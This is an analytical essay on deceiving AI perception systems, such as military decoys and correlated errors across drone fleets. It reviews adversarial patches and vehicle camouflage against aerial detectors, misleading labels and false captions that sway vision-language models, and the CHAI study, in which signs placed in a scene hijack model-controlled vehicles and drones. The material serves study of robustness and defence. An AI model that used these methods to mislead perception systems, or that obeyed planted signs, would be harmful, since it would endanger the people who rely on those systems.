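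Suppose the odds start even and each look at a decoy favours "tank" by 4 to 1. After three looks, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5 per cent. If a fourth look favours "not a tank" by 4 to 1, the odds fall to 16 to 1, which is still 94 per cent. The early impression persists, much as it did with Heuer's analysts, but they gave extra weight to whatever came first and explained away the rest, while this calculation gives the same result in any order.

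Multiplying the odds is correct only if the looks are independent, and three frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same look. The correct probability may then be nearer 80 per cent than 98.5. Software that ignores this will become very confident that a decoy is real just because it has taken many frames of it.

Combining frames still usually helps. When Beery and colleagues took the most confident answer from each short sequence of pictures, the error at new sites fell from 41 to 35 per cent. But under this rule, a single confident mistake can determine the answer for the whole sequence.

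The software's estimate concerns one object in one place and may last for seconds or hours. It doesn't include a theory of the enemy's plans. A deceiver can create the estimate by showing consistent cues for long enough. This is closer to putting washing and smoke on the dummy landing craft than to sending Garbo's reports.

### A hundred drones with the same software

Two drones that run the same model and receive the same picture will judge a dummy the same way, while two human pilots may disagree about it. This changes what a deceiver can expect from a decoy, even if the average result stays the same.

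If a decoy fools each of 100 drones with probability 0.3, and the drones err independently, the average number fooled is 100 × 0.3 = 30. The variance is 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 4.6. In roughly 19 out of 20 such attacks, the decoys fool between 21 and 39 drones. The chance of fooling 50 or more is below one in 10,000.

Now suppose the drones all succeed or fail together. The decoys fool all 100 with probability 0.3 and none with probability 0.7. The average is still 30, but the standard deviation is about 46, ten times as large, and the result is never near 30.

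Real drones fall between these extremes because they look from different angles and distances. If the correlation between any two drones' errors is *r*, the variance is 21 × (1 + 99*r*).

| Correlation between drones | Average number fooled | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 33 |
| 1 | 30 | 46 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the spread. Which side gains depends on what each side needs. If the attacker needs 50 drones to ignore the decoys, independent errors make success almost certain, while fully shared errors give the defender a 30 per cent chance of stopping the attack. But a defender who can survive 70 hits but not 100 would prefer the errors to be independent.

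Buying software from several companies would reduce the correlation only if the companies' models made different mistakes. Dan's results give some reason to doubt that they would, because models from three companies misjudged the same cube in the same way, and all three were less accurate when the shortcut was misleading. But his test was not designed to measure how often the models fail on the same items, and it used simple blocks, so the results may not hold for tanks.

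People also share errors. Most of the German high command expected a landing at Calais, and analysts who train together may pick up the same habits. But an army can't put exact copies of one interpreter's eyes and judgement in 100 aircraft, as it can with software.

### Models that can read

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words. It can describe a drone's video, and it can also read a sign in the video or a report that comes with it, so a deceiver can use words again.

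The simplest case is a false label. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed 1,162 objects beside a handwritten note naming something else, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The notes reduced the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by an average of 26 points. Among larger models that can hold a conversation, the drop varied widely. GPT-4o fell from 99.5 to 96.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3 to 91.1, while one small open model fell from 98 to 40. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found CLIP worse than simpler classifiers at resisting written words, though better at resisting misleading visual associations. Training with language seems to have caused both differences.

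Misleading writing can also change what a machine does. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs in scenes that vision-language models were using to control vehicles. In simulation, their best success rates were 95.5 per cent for tracking an object from the air, 81.8 per cent for driving and 72.8 per cent for landing a drone. They reached at least 87 per cent with a real robotic vehicle. The attack requires no hacking of the software (UC Santa Cruz, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, 2026). These top rates came from signs that the researchers had refined by repeated testing, and some simpler signs failed.

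A robot should obey a sign that warns of a closed road, so ignoring all writing would be a poor remedy. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* and found that they either missed useful signs or followed harmful ones. A design that judged the signs separately from deciding what to do kept more than 95 per cent of the useful ones and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 per cent.

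A false report about what a picture shows is closer to what Garbo did than a false sign is, because a false sign is still closer to a cue than to a story. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, gave six models 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, each with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. They also tried a two-step setup in which the model described the picture in the first step and the sentence was added only in the second.

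| Model | Picture alone | Picture with false sentence | Picture described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 did far worse with the false sentence than without it, but the other five models did better. They may have improved partly because the instructions in the second column also told them to trust the picture, and partly because a false sentence can point to the detail in dispute. GPT-5.1's score also depended on which model wrote the sentence. Gemini wrote the originals, and when GPT-4o wrote new ones for a subset of 100 pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68 per cent. On the odd pictures, vague false statements helped GPT-5.1, while detailed ones caused its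 poor performance.

The study also allows a rough test of whether a false sentence works better when it fits what the model already expects. On ordinary pictures, where the false sentence contradicted both the picture and common sense, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 39.1 per cent. The drop was larger in percentage points than on the odd pictures but smaller in proportion, since the model kept 61 per cent of its accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 30 per cent on the odd ones. The two sets of pictures differ too much to settle the question.

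Trusting a report over a picture can be reasonable if the model reads pictures badly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) measured how much weight models gave a picture of a ruler when a sentence gave a slightly different reading. If the ruler shows 0.60, the sentence gives 0.70 and the model answers 0.675, the picture has a weight of 0.25. Judging by the models' error rates, the ideal weight on the picture was between 0.15 and 0.54. The actual weights ran from 0.01, which almost ignores the picture, to 0.49. The two models that read the ruler worst were furthest below their ideal weights.

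Language models are also prone to anchoring, in which an arbitrary first number pulls later estimates towards it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that higher anchors mostly raised the estimates of six small, older models, by widely varying amounts. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarizes later research as showing that models can resist an anchor when confident, even if wrong, and remain susceptible when unsure, even if right. Heuer's analysts likewise relied most on their expectations when the evidence was ambiguous. An inflated early count of enemy tanks might therefore distort a model's later estimates, though these experiments used general numerical questions, not battlefield reports.

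Narrative deception is possible again wherever a model both reads reports and looks at pictures, but the evidence so far covers only its simplest form, in which one sentence, sign or number changes one answer or action. Fortitude had to survive weeks of contrary evidence, and a model that keeps no record of earlier reports cannot hold a false belief for that long. A system that writes daily summaries and reads them the next morning could, because an error in Monday's summary becomes part of Tuesday's evidence. The arrangement that helped GPT-5.1 would also suit a human intelligence staff. The photo interpreter would write down what is in the picture before reading the agents' reports.

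## Must a false target resemble the real one?

In his Belfer Center report, Marcus Comiter compares attacks on AI to the inflatable tanks of 1944. He notes that the balloons had to look like tanks because people would study the photographs, whereas a few stray marks or altered pixels can be enough to mislead an AI system. He is right that a false target for software need not look like the real thing to a person, but the difference is smaller than he suggests. Armies used decoys that looked nothing like their targets long before they used AI, and many of the patterns that mislead software do have something in common with the real object.

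### The eye, the signal and the model

A dummy tank looks like a real one because it has roughly the right outline, size and colour, at least from the distance at which the enemy will see it.

Radar chaff resembles an aircraft only in the signal that a radar measures. It consists of thin strips of foil or metal-coated fibre, which an aircraft releases in a cloud. Radio waves from the radar push the electrons in each strip back and forth, and the moving electrons send out radio waves of their own. These waves are strongest when the strip is about half as long as the radar's wavelength (about 5 centimetres for a 10-centimetre wavelength), because the current then resonates.

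Engineers express the strength of an echo as an area. A half-wave strip has an echo of about 0.15 times the wavelength squared, averaged over all the directions it might point. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, that is 15 square centimetres. About 6,700 strips can therefore match an aircraft with a 10-square-metre echo, if they are far enough apart not to shield one another.

Chaff resembles an aircraft only in what the radar measures. A person would see a glittering cloud. A radar with a wavelength of one metre would receive almost no echo from strips this short, and a radar that also measured speed could be used to distinguish the cloud from an aircraft, because air resistance stops the cloud within seconds. British bombers first used chaff on a large scale in 1943, so false targets no longer had to look like real ones even before the Allies put their balloons in the fields of Kent.

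The dummy tank and the chaff work the same way, since each reproduces what a particular instrument measures, whether that instrument is the eye or a radar. Adversarial examples work differently. If a camera takes an accurate picture of a plastic turtle with an odd pattern on its shell and the software labels it a rifle, the turtle resembles a rifle only in the model's features, the numbers it calculates from the picture before choosing a label. This kind of resemblance is harder to plan for, because the right length for chaff is the same for every radar of a given wavelength, while a model's features depend on its training and may change when its owner retrains it.

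### How small changes add up

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "tank" if the total is above zero. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀₀

A deceiver who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change raises the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all 10,000 changes together raise it by 10.

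Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half raise the score and half lower it. The typical total of *n* random changes is √*n* times the size of one change, which here is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The chosen changes are therefore 100 times as effective as random ones, and would be 1,000 times as effective in a picture with a million pixels.

A standard formula turns the score into a probability. The model gives a picture that scores −5 a 0.7 per cent probability of being a tank. Random changes typically move that probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The chosen changes raise the score to +5, and the probability to 99.3 per cent.

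*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument, which explains why a model can work well with a grainy camera and still be easy to mislead on purpose. It also helps to explain transfer, where changes designed to fool one model also fool another. If a second model's weights have the same sign as the first's for three quarters of the pixels, then 7,500 of the changes raise its score and 2,500 lower it, and the score still rises by 5.

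A deep network consists of many layers of weighted sums, with a simple rule between them, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers favour such rules because nearly linear networks are easy to train, and that for small changes to any one picture, the whole network behaves much like a single weighted sum. They tested this by making each pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, choosing whichever direction increased the network's error. One deep network then misread 89.4 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Each pixel had changed by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is a large change, but people could still read the digits. In an ordinary photograph, changing each pixel by about one brightness step in a standard image file was enough to alter the label.

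*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were less linear in the direction of these attacks than in random directions, which rules out the simplest version of the linear explanation. The attacks still succeeded, so small changes can evidently add up in a network that is only roughly linear.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* that detectors are generally less sensitive than classifiers to tiny pixel changes. They instead changed the whole visible surface of each vehicle and tried to keep the result plausible to people.

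### Static, a toaster and a turtle

The best-known false targets for classifiers date from 2014 to 2017, and the networks they misled are now old.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred pictures by making random changes and keeping those that raised a network's score for one of its 1,000 labels. Some of the pictures looked like the static on an untuned television. After 20,000 rounds, the network's confidence in the static pictures was at least 99 per cent for 45 labels, but the median across all the labels was only 22 per cent. For pictures built from regular shapes and repeated patterns, the median was 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds.

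People could not have named the objects in these pictures, but once they knew the label, they could often see where it came from. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell a little. The patterned pictures exaggerated real cues and left out the object, much as a few rows of lamps in an empty field once passed for an airfield at night.

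Sometimes a false target needs none of the real one's features. Goodfellow and colleagues showed 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained to recognise digits, and it confidently identified a digit in 98 per cent of them. The noise was unlike the network's training data, and the network had no "none of these" option.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a printed sticker designed to make a classifier output "toaster". The classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99 per cent confidence. In a separate test on hundreds of photographs, the paper's patches were far more effective decoys than a picture of a real toaster pasted in at the same size.

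Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because the classifier had to give one label to a scene containing several things, so it had learned to pick the most striking one. They expected a detector to report both the false toaster and the banana. The sticker was less effective against a phone app whose model they had not studied, and worked there only when it filled much of the picture.

A flat sticker has to work from only a limited range of angles. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tried to make an object that would mislead a classifier from any side. They designed the surface of a 3D-printed turtle using many simulated viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions, then took 100 photographs of it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2. It also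 labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. It correctly classified unaltered versions of both objects.

No person would think to check whether the turtle was a false rifle. But Athalye and colleagues also found that they generally had to change an object more to make a pattern work under a wider range of conditions. A pattern for outdoor use, where distance and weather also vary, is therefore unlikely to be as faint as one that works in a digital file.

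### Defects or real regularities?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit real regularities in ordinary photographs rather than a defect in the model. These regularities help to predict the label, but people do not notice them, and a slight change to the picture can make them indicate a different label.

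Their main experiment used small pictures in ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships. They altered each training picture, too slightly for people to notice, until a classifier put it in a different class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones.

The new model scored 63.3 per cent. If the alterations had been meaningless, it should have done no better than chance, 10 per cent. In a harder version, every picture from one class received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on the visible objects would have got the normal pictures wrong. The new model still scored 43.7 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for one trained on correctly labelled pictures. The invisible alterations must have contained information about real cats.

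Some adversarial examples may exploit quirks of a single model rather than real regularities in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a model from different random starting points and checked whether attacks on the original also affected the copies. An attack that exploits a real regularity should affect the copies, because they learn the same regularities, while an attack that exploits a quirk of the original should not. When each pixel could change by at most one brightness step out of 255, about 64 per cent of the successful attacks had little effect on the copies. When the limit was eight steps, only 0.2 per cent had little effect.

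Crawford and colleagues also repeated the mislabelling experiment with attacks designed not to affect the copies. The new models scored 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. Slight random cropping, rotation and recolouring restored the correct label in 86 per cent of these attacks, while ordinary attacks still worked 95 per cent of the time after the same changes.

A physical decoy has to work from different angles and in different light, so it probably cannot depend on a quirk that a slight rotation destroys. If it has to use visual patterns that actually occur with tanks, it is closer to a traditional decoy than Comiter's example of a few altered pixels suggests.

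Two objections weaken this conclusion. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a 2023 paper, questions how useful the fragile regularities are, because if they were useful, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism. A network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. An attack can slightly activate many unrelated features whose overlaps together strongly activate the one the attacker wants, just as small changes to the 10,000 pixels add up to a large effect.

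In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made a network easier to mislead, and that training it to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. If overlap is the main cause, a mixture of unrelated cues that happen to overlap with "tank" in that network might be enough for a false tank, without any cue that belongs to a tank. Gorton and Lewis note that researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

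Making a model harder to mislead may push the deceiver back towards making the false target look like the real one. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a more resistant system. Some successful attacks also changed what people saw, and one altered picture of a house looked like a road to both the model and human viewers. These are only a few examples, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that resistance to attack does not guarantee that a model sorts pictures as people do.

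### Do people make the same mistakes?

If adversarial examples contain real cues, people might be able to pick up some of them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that had misled classifiers and asked them, in most of the experiments, to guess the machine's answer. The table gives results from six of their tests, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) recalculated them in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

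| Task | Agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned picture: machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Patterned picture: machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Patterned picture: choose from 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight pictures | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digit: choose from nine digits | 16% | 11% |
| Altered 3D object: machine's label or a random one | 60% | 50% |

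Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to the machine's mistakes. They emphasised the share of participants who did better than chance, which was close to 90 per cent even with 48 labels. But a participant who matched the machine on only two of 48 pictures counted as doing better than chance. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on even half of the pictures.

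Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were guessing from colour and rough shape. One picture, which the network confidently called a volcano, contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is easy to pick from random labels, but much harder to pick when the alternatives are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With four random labels, people chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. With four labels that shared the obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. People could see some of the cues but could not identify the object from them. The network had been more than 99 per cent confident with all 1,000 labels available.

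Subtle alterations to ordinary photographs also have a small effect on people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The photograph did not have to show a cat, but one version had been altered to make networks more likely to label it as one. Given unlimited time, people chose that version about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. This fits the view that some of the regularities are real. The effect is of little use to a deceiver, because it influences people's choices only when the visible object gives them no other basis for choosing, and an interpreter would still call the turtle a turtle.

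Patterns that look much the same to a person can also have very different effects on a detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a 2026 paper, tested splinter-shaped camouflage on computer-generated people. The detector's average precision fell from 70 per cent with randomly arranged splinters to 26 per cent with an arrangement optimised against the detector in the same colours. Changing the colours removed most of the advantage, so the pattern depended on a particular combination of shape and colour that a person would have no reason to notice.

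### Making the real object look false

A deceiver can also leave the false targets as they are and make the real one resemble them. Missile engineers call this anti-simulation. Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow lighter objects, so an empty balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead. Building a balloon that looks exactly like a bare warhead is difficult, because the defender may measure its shape, temperature and rotation. It is easier to enclose the warhead in a balloon and release it among empty ones. The balloons don't have to match, because if they all differ, being different doesn't reveal which one holds the warhead.

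Suppose a defender cannot tell 20 empty balloons from one that holds a warhead. Each balloon has a 1 in 21 chance of being the real one, so ten interceptors that never miss would have about a 48 per cent chance of destroying the warhead. A better classifier could not improve on this, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes the balloons. The defender would need a sensor that measured something the balloons did not hide.

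On the ground, the equivalent is a real tank that looks like an inflatable one. This disguise would achieve little against a detector that had never learned to recognise dummies, since it would probably report both as tanks, but it becomes useful once the detector has learned to reject dummies. If an army retrains its detector on a thousand pictures of inflatable tanks labelled "dummy", the model learns whatever separates them from real ones, perhaps visible seams or rounded edges. It then labels a real tank with those features a dummy too, and the more it relies on them, the more confident it is in that label.

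Human staffs had a similar weakness. Whaley found that they simply took dummies they had identified off the map, so a real tank that passed for a dummy would have been removed too.

How much the deceiver gains depends on how much harm a missed target could do. A country facing a nuclear warhead has to try to shoot down every balloon, so the disguise uses up its interceptors. An army hunting tanks can ignore doubtful ones, so the disguise may save the tank. In the earlier example with ten objects, a disguise that lowered the most obvious tank's score from 0.95 to the dummy's 0.75 would force the observer to report both or neither.

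## Do adversarial patterns work outdoors?

Researchers made software mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, but they did not have to photograph it from the air. A pattern on a military vehicle faces harder conditions. Printing changes its colours, distance blurs its detail and a slanting view squashes it, while the light varies and the vehicle moves. Many researchers avoid these conditions by pasting the pattern into an image file, so it matters a great deal whether a result comes from an edited image or an outdoor test.

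### A Jeep in the desert

For their 2022 report, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with high desert and dense foliage while a drone photographer filmed it from up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They tested the patches on three Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The attacker knew everything about all three detectors, which is the best case for an attacker.

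In a digital version of the test, the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three models. The printed patches had an effect only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve the pattern from any higher. At 100 feet, they made a detector report the Jeep as two separate objects. The report gives no detection rate for the printed patches, so it is unclear exactly how much weaker they were than the digital ones.

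The digital and printed patches were also tested on different scenes. The digital patches were added to the image collections the models were trained on, two of which showed towns and cities. The printed patches may have failed partly because the desert differed from the training images.

The 100-foot limit applies only to that camera and those patches, because a pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it covers. If each pixel covers 3 centimetres of ground, a patch 1.2 metres wide spans 40 pixels. At twice the height with the same lens, it spans 20 and its finer details merge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field. That seems too large, because a distant aircraft needs a longer lens to see the vehicle at all, and the lens enlarges the patch too. They argue more convincingly that a detector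 may recognise a vehicle from fewer pixels than the pattern needs to work. They recommend running models on the same image at several sizes, since a patch is very unlikely to work at all of them.

### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues calculated that a detector running at 30 frames a second would still find a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds if the pattern worked in 99 per cent of frames. They assumed the 99 per cent rate and did not measure it.

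The arithmetic is right if each frame is an independent trial, as an endnote in the report assumes. The chance of a minute without a detection would then be 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 70 million.

Detection results in neighbouring frames are not independent. Suppose the result stays the same for a stretch of frames, and the detector has a 1 per cent chance of finding the vehicle in each new stretch. It still finds the vehicle in 1 per cent of frames overall, but the detections come in bursts.

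| Result stays the same for | Average time between bursts | Chance of no detection in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds | almost 0 |
| 10 frames | 33 seconds | 16% |
| 30 frames (1 second) | 100 seconds | 55% |
| 150 frames (5 seconds) | 500 seconds | 89% |

Correlated errors give the vehicle much longer to get away unseen, but they can also help the observer. Starting a track from every detection would produce too many false alarms, so a tracker might require three detections within ten frames. If errors are independent, a vehicle detected in 1 per cent of frames meets that condition only about once every 16 minutes. If detections come in one-second bursts, every burst meets it, about once every 100 seconds. The 3.3-second figure helps the observer only if the software can join isolated detections into a path, which is easier on an empty road than in traffic.

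### A sheet of paper on a car roof

Printed patches worked from higher up in an earlier trial. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) filmed full-size cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The patch was a sheet of paper about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The detector was YOLOv3, a 2018 design that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars, and the attacker again had full knowledge of it.

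From a height of 40 metres, the patches cut the detector's scores for a grey and a white car to between 20 and 34 per cent of their normal values, across sun and shade, and parked and moving cars. At 60 metres the results were more mixed. A blue car in the shade kept 21 per cent of its score, while the grey and white cars, parked in the sun, kept 51 and 75 per cent, compared with 25 and 29 per cent in the same conditions at 40 metres. The extra height may explain the difference, but the tests also took place at different sites, with different cameras and separately designed patches.

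A lower score does not always mean a missed car. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5, the detector misses it when the score falls to 29 per cent of normal (0.26) but still finds it at 75 per cent (0.68). The differences between cars also support the point about correlated errors, since a patch that does badly on the white car will do badly for much of the film.

Du and colleagues compared the patched cars outdoors only with bare ones, so the outdoor figures do not show how much the patch's design added. In their digital tests, even a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average score by 29 per cent at one site and 51 per cent at the other, against 71 and 88 per cent for the designed patch.

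Digital tests also failed to predict which design would work better outdoors. Strips laid on the ground around a car did better than the roof patch on screen but worse outdoors, where the grey and white cars with strips kept 43 and 75 per cent of their scores. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* suggests that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, while small errors in placement or viewpoint make the strips less effective. That 2026 paper credits its outdoor results to Du and colleagues, and the numbers are identical, so it adds new digital evidence but doesn't independently confirm the outdoor results.

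### The 2026 results

Three other papers from 2026 describe camouflage that covers more of the target than a roof patch does. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage for a whole car. Fang and colleagues used an image generator to repaint vehicles to match their surroundings. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* tested splinter patterns on people's clothing. In a fourth paper, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied how printing and distance affect flat patches on vehicles.

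The table gives the main detector results. The figures are average precision, except in the last two rows. The papers calculate average precision differently, so only the change within a row means much.

| Source | Model attacked | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital-to-Physical Transfer* | YOLOv3 | Digital, roof patch | 56% to 6% (random pattern: 20%) |
| Fang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Digital, aerial photographs | 98% to 18% or 28%, depending on the style |
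| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage* | YOLOv10 | Digital, computer-generated people | 59–70% with random splinters, 26–29% with designed ones |
| Lou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Simulated car at 5–20 metres | 53% to 2% |
| Lou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Toy car at 20–50 centimetres | 91% to 28% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Four detectors | Simulated city, from 19–63 metres up | 3–7% of vehicles lost (ordinary decal: 1–5%) |
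| Shrestha and colleagues | RetinaNet | Toy vehicles, scaled to similar heights | None lost in 21 pairs of photographs |

Lou and colleagues used a 1:24 scale toy car, so their camera distances correspond to roughly 5 to 12 metres from a real car, well inside the range at which the Jeep's patches still had some effect. Their pattern worked best in normal light, where the detector's average precision was 18 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in strong light and 36 per cent in low light. Other designs lost far more of their effectiveness between the simulator and the toy car. One cut average precision to 19 per cent in the simulator but left it at 83 per cent on the toy car.

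Larger models were also harder to fool. In the simulator, Lou and colleagues' camouflage, designed against YOLOv3, reduced average precision only from 90 to 74 per cent for DINO and from 94 to 67 per cent for GLIP. An army that buys a newer detector may therefore avoid much of the effect, although the deceiver could redesign the pattern against that model.

The results of Fang and colleagues are less favourable to the observer. Camouflage designed against Faster R-CNN also reduced the average precision of YOLOv8, a newer detector, from 95 to 19 per cent. General-purpose models that handle both images and text recognised that a vehicle was present in 96 per cent of the normal pictures and 11 per cent of the altered ones. But the image generator made a new pattern for each picture and did not model the vehicle's shape or materials. In the physical test, a projector cast the camouflage onto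 3D-printed models in front of a phone camera. This clearly lowered the detector's confidence, but a projector, unlike paint, can change the pattern at will.

Coverage seems to explain much of the splinter patterns' success. When *Structured Adversarial Camouflage* added them as patches to people in ordinary photographs, average precision fell by only 2 to 6 points compared with random splinters. When the patterns covered the clothing, the drop was 32 to 43 points. The paper leaves physical tests for future work.

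### What printing and distance take away

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on a real printer and scanned the result. The printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid than the requested ones. A pattern limited to these duller colours was stronger than an unrestricted one against three segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, but weaker against another segmentation model and two of the four detectors.

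Vividness did not explain the result, because success against one segmentation model ranged from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent across three palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and vividness but different hues. The success of the splinter patterns depended just as much on colour. If the exact hues matter this much, fading and dust could matter too, though neither paper tested them.

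Distance reduced the patches' effect more consistently. The next table shows how often one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, missed a simulated vehicle with the patch after finding it without the patch. The patch was 2 metres wide, and the camera pointed almost straight down.

| Height of camera | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 18% |
| 40–50 metres | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 4% |

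Each row is based on only 55 to 68 views of three vehicles, but the trend is steep. The sharpest fall comes at about 30 metres, where the Jeep's patches also failed, though this may be a coincidence because the cameras and patches were different. Angle also mattered. Across all heights, the model lost 29 per cent of vehicles seen from within 10 degrees of vertical and none at more than 60 degrees. The figure varied less with the time of day, from 11 to 17 per cent.

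Another experiment in the same paper helps explain why digital demonstrations look so strong. Shrestha and colleagues took 24 images and designed a separate patch for each, using only printable colours. Every patch succeeded, and on average they erased 26 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single printable patch designed for every vehicle and viewpoint succeeded on 42 per cent of the same images and erased only 3 per cent. A real vehicle needs this kind of general patch because it cannot change its pattern for every frame.

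The toy-vehicle result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 21 trials were independent, the true success rate is probably below 13.3 per cent, since a higher rate would produce no successes less than one time in 20. The simulation's prediction of 12.1 per cent is still possible. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to about 35 per cent. The one success came at closer range, below the simulated heights, and Shrestha and colleagues rightly excluded it. They make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

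### Was the scepticism justified?

None of the 2026 papers adds a test of a full-size vehicle outdoors, so they do not overturn Zhang and colleagues' doubts about concealment. The older trial by Du and colleagues is a better challenge because it shows that 100 feet is not a general limit and contradicts the claim that a moving vehicle cannot usefully carry a patch on its roof. But the trial involved three cars and one detector that the attacker knew completely, and the patch seemed to lose much of its effect between 40 and 60 metres.

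Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected cherry-picking. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer*, the designed roof patch lowered the detector's average precision by 50 points, but a random patch lowered it by 36. A result reported without this comparison can greatly overstate the effect of the design.

Whole-vehicle camouflage is the approach most likely to prove the sceptics wrong. It covers more pixels than a roof patch, and from more directions, so it could still work at greater distances. The evidence is strong in digital tests and encouraging in tests on a toy car. A convincing test would involve filming a full-size vehicle painted in the camouflage and another painted in an ordinary pattern with the same colours, both from several heights, and running the footage through models that the designers had not seen.

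### A decoy does not have to work every time

All of these tests measured how well patterns hide objects. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left decoys for later work, and their argument about video is much weaker for decoys. A pattern that hides a vehicle has to work in nearly every frame, while a false target only has to appear often enough for the tracker to accept it.

If errors are independent between frames, a pattern that hides a tank in 70 per cent of frames is a poor disguise against the tracker that needs three detections in ten frames. The tank is still detected in 30 per cent of frames, so any ten frames have a 62 per cent chance of containing the three detections needed to start a track. A pattern that makes the detector report a false tank in only 30 per cent of frames has the same chance of starting a track, which makes it a useful decoy. Similarly, software that could follow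 a real vehicle from one detection every 3.3 seconds could also follow a false one detected equally rarely.

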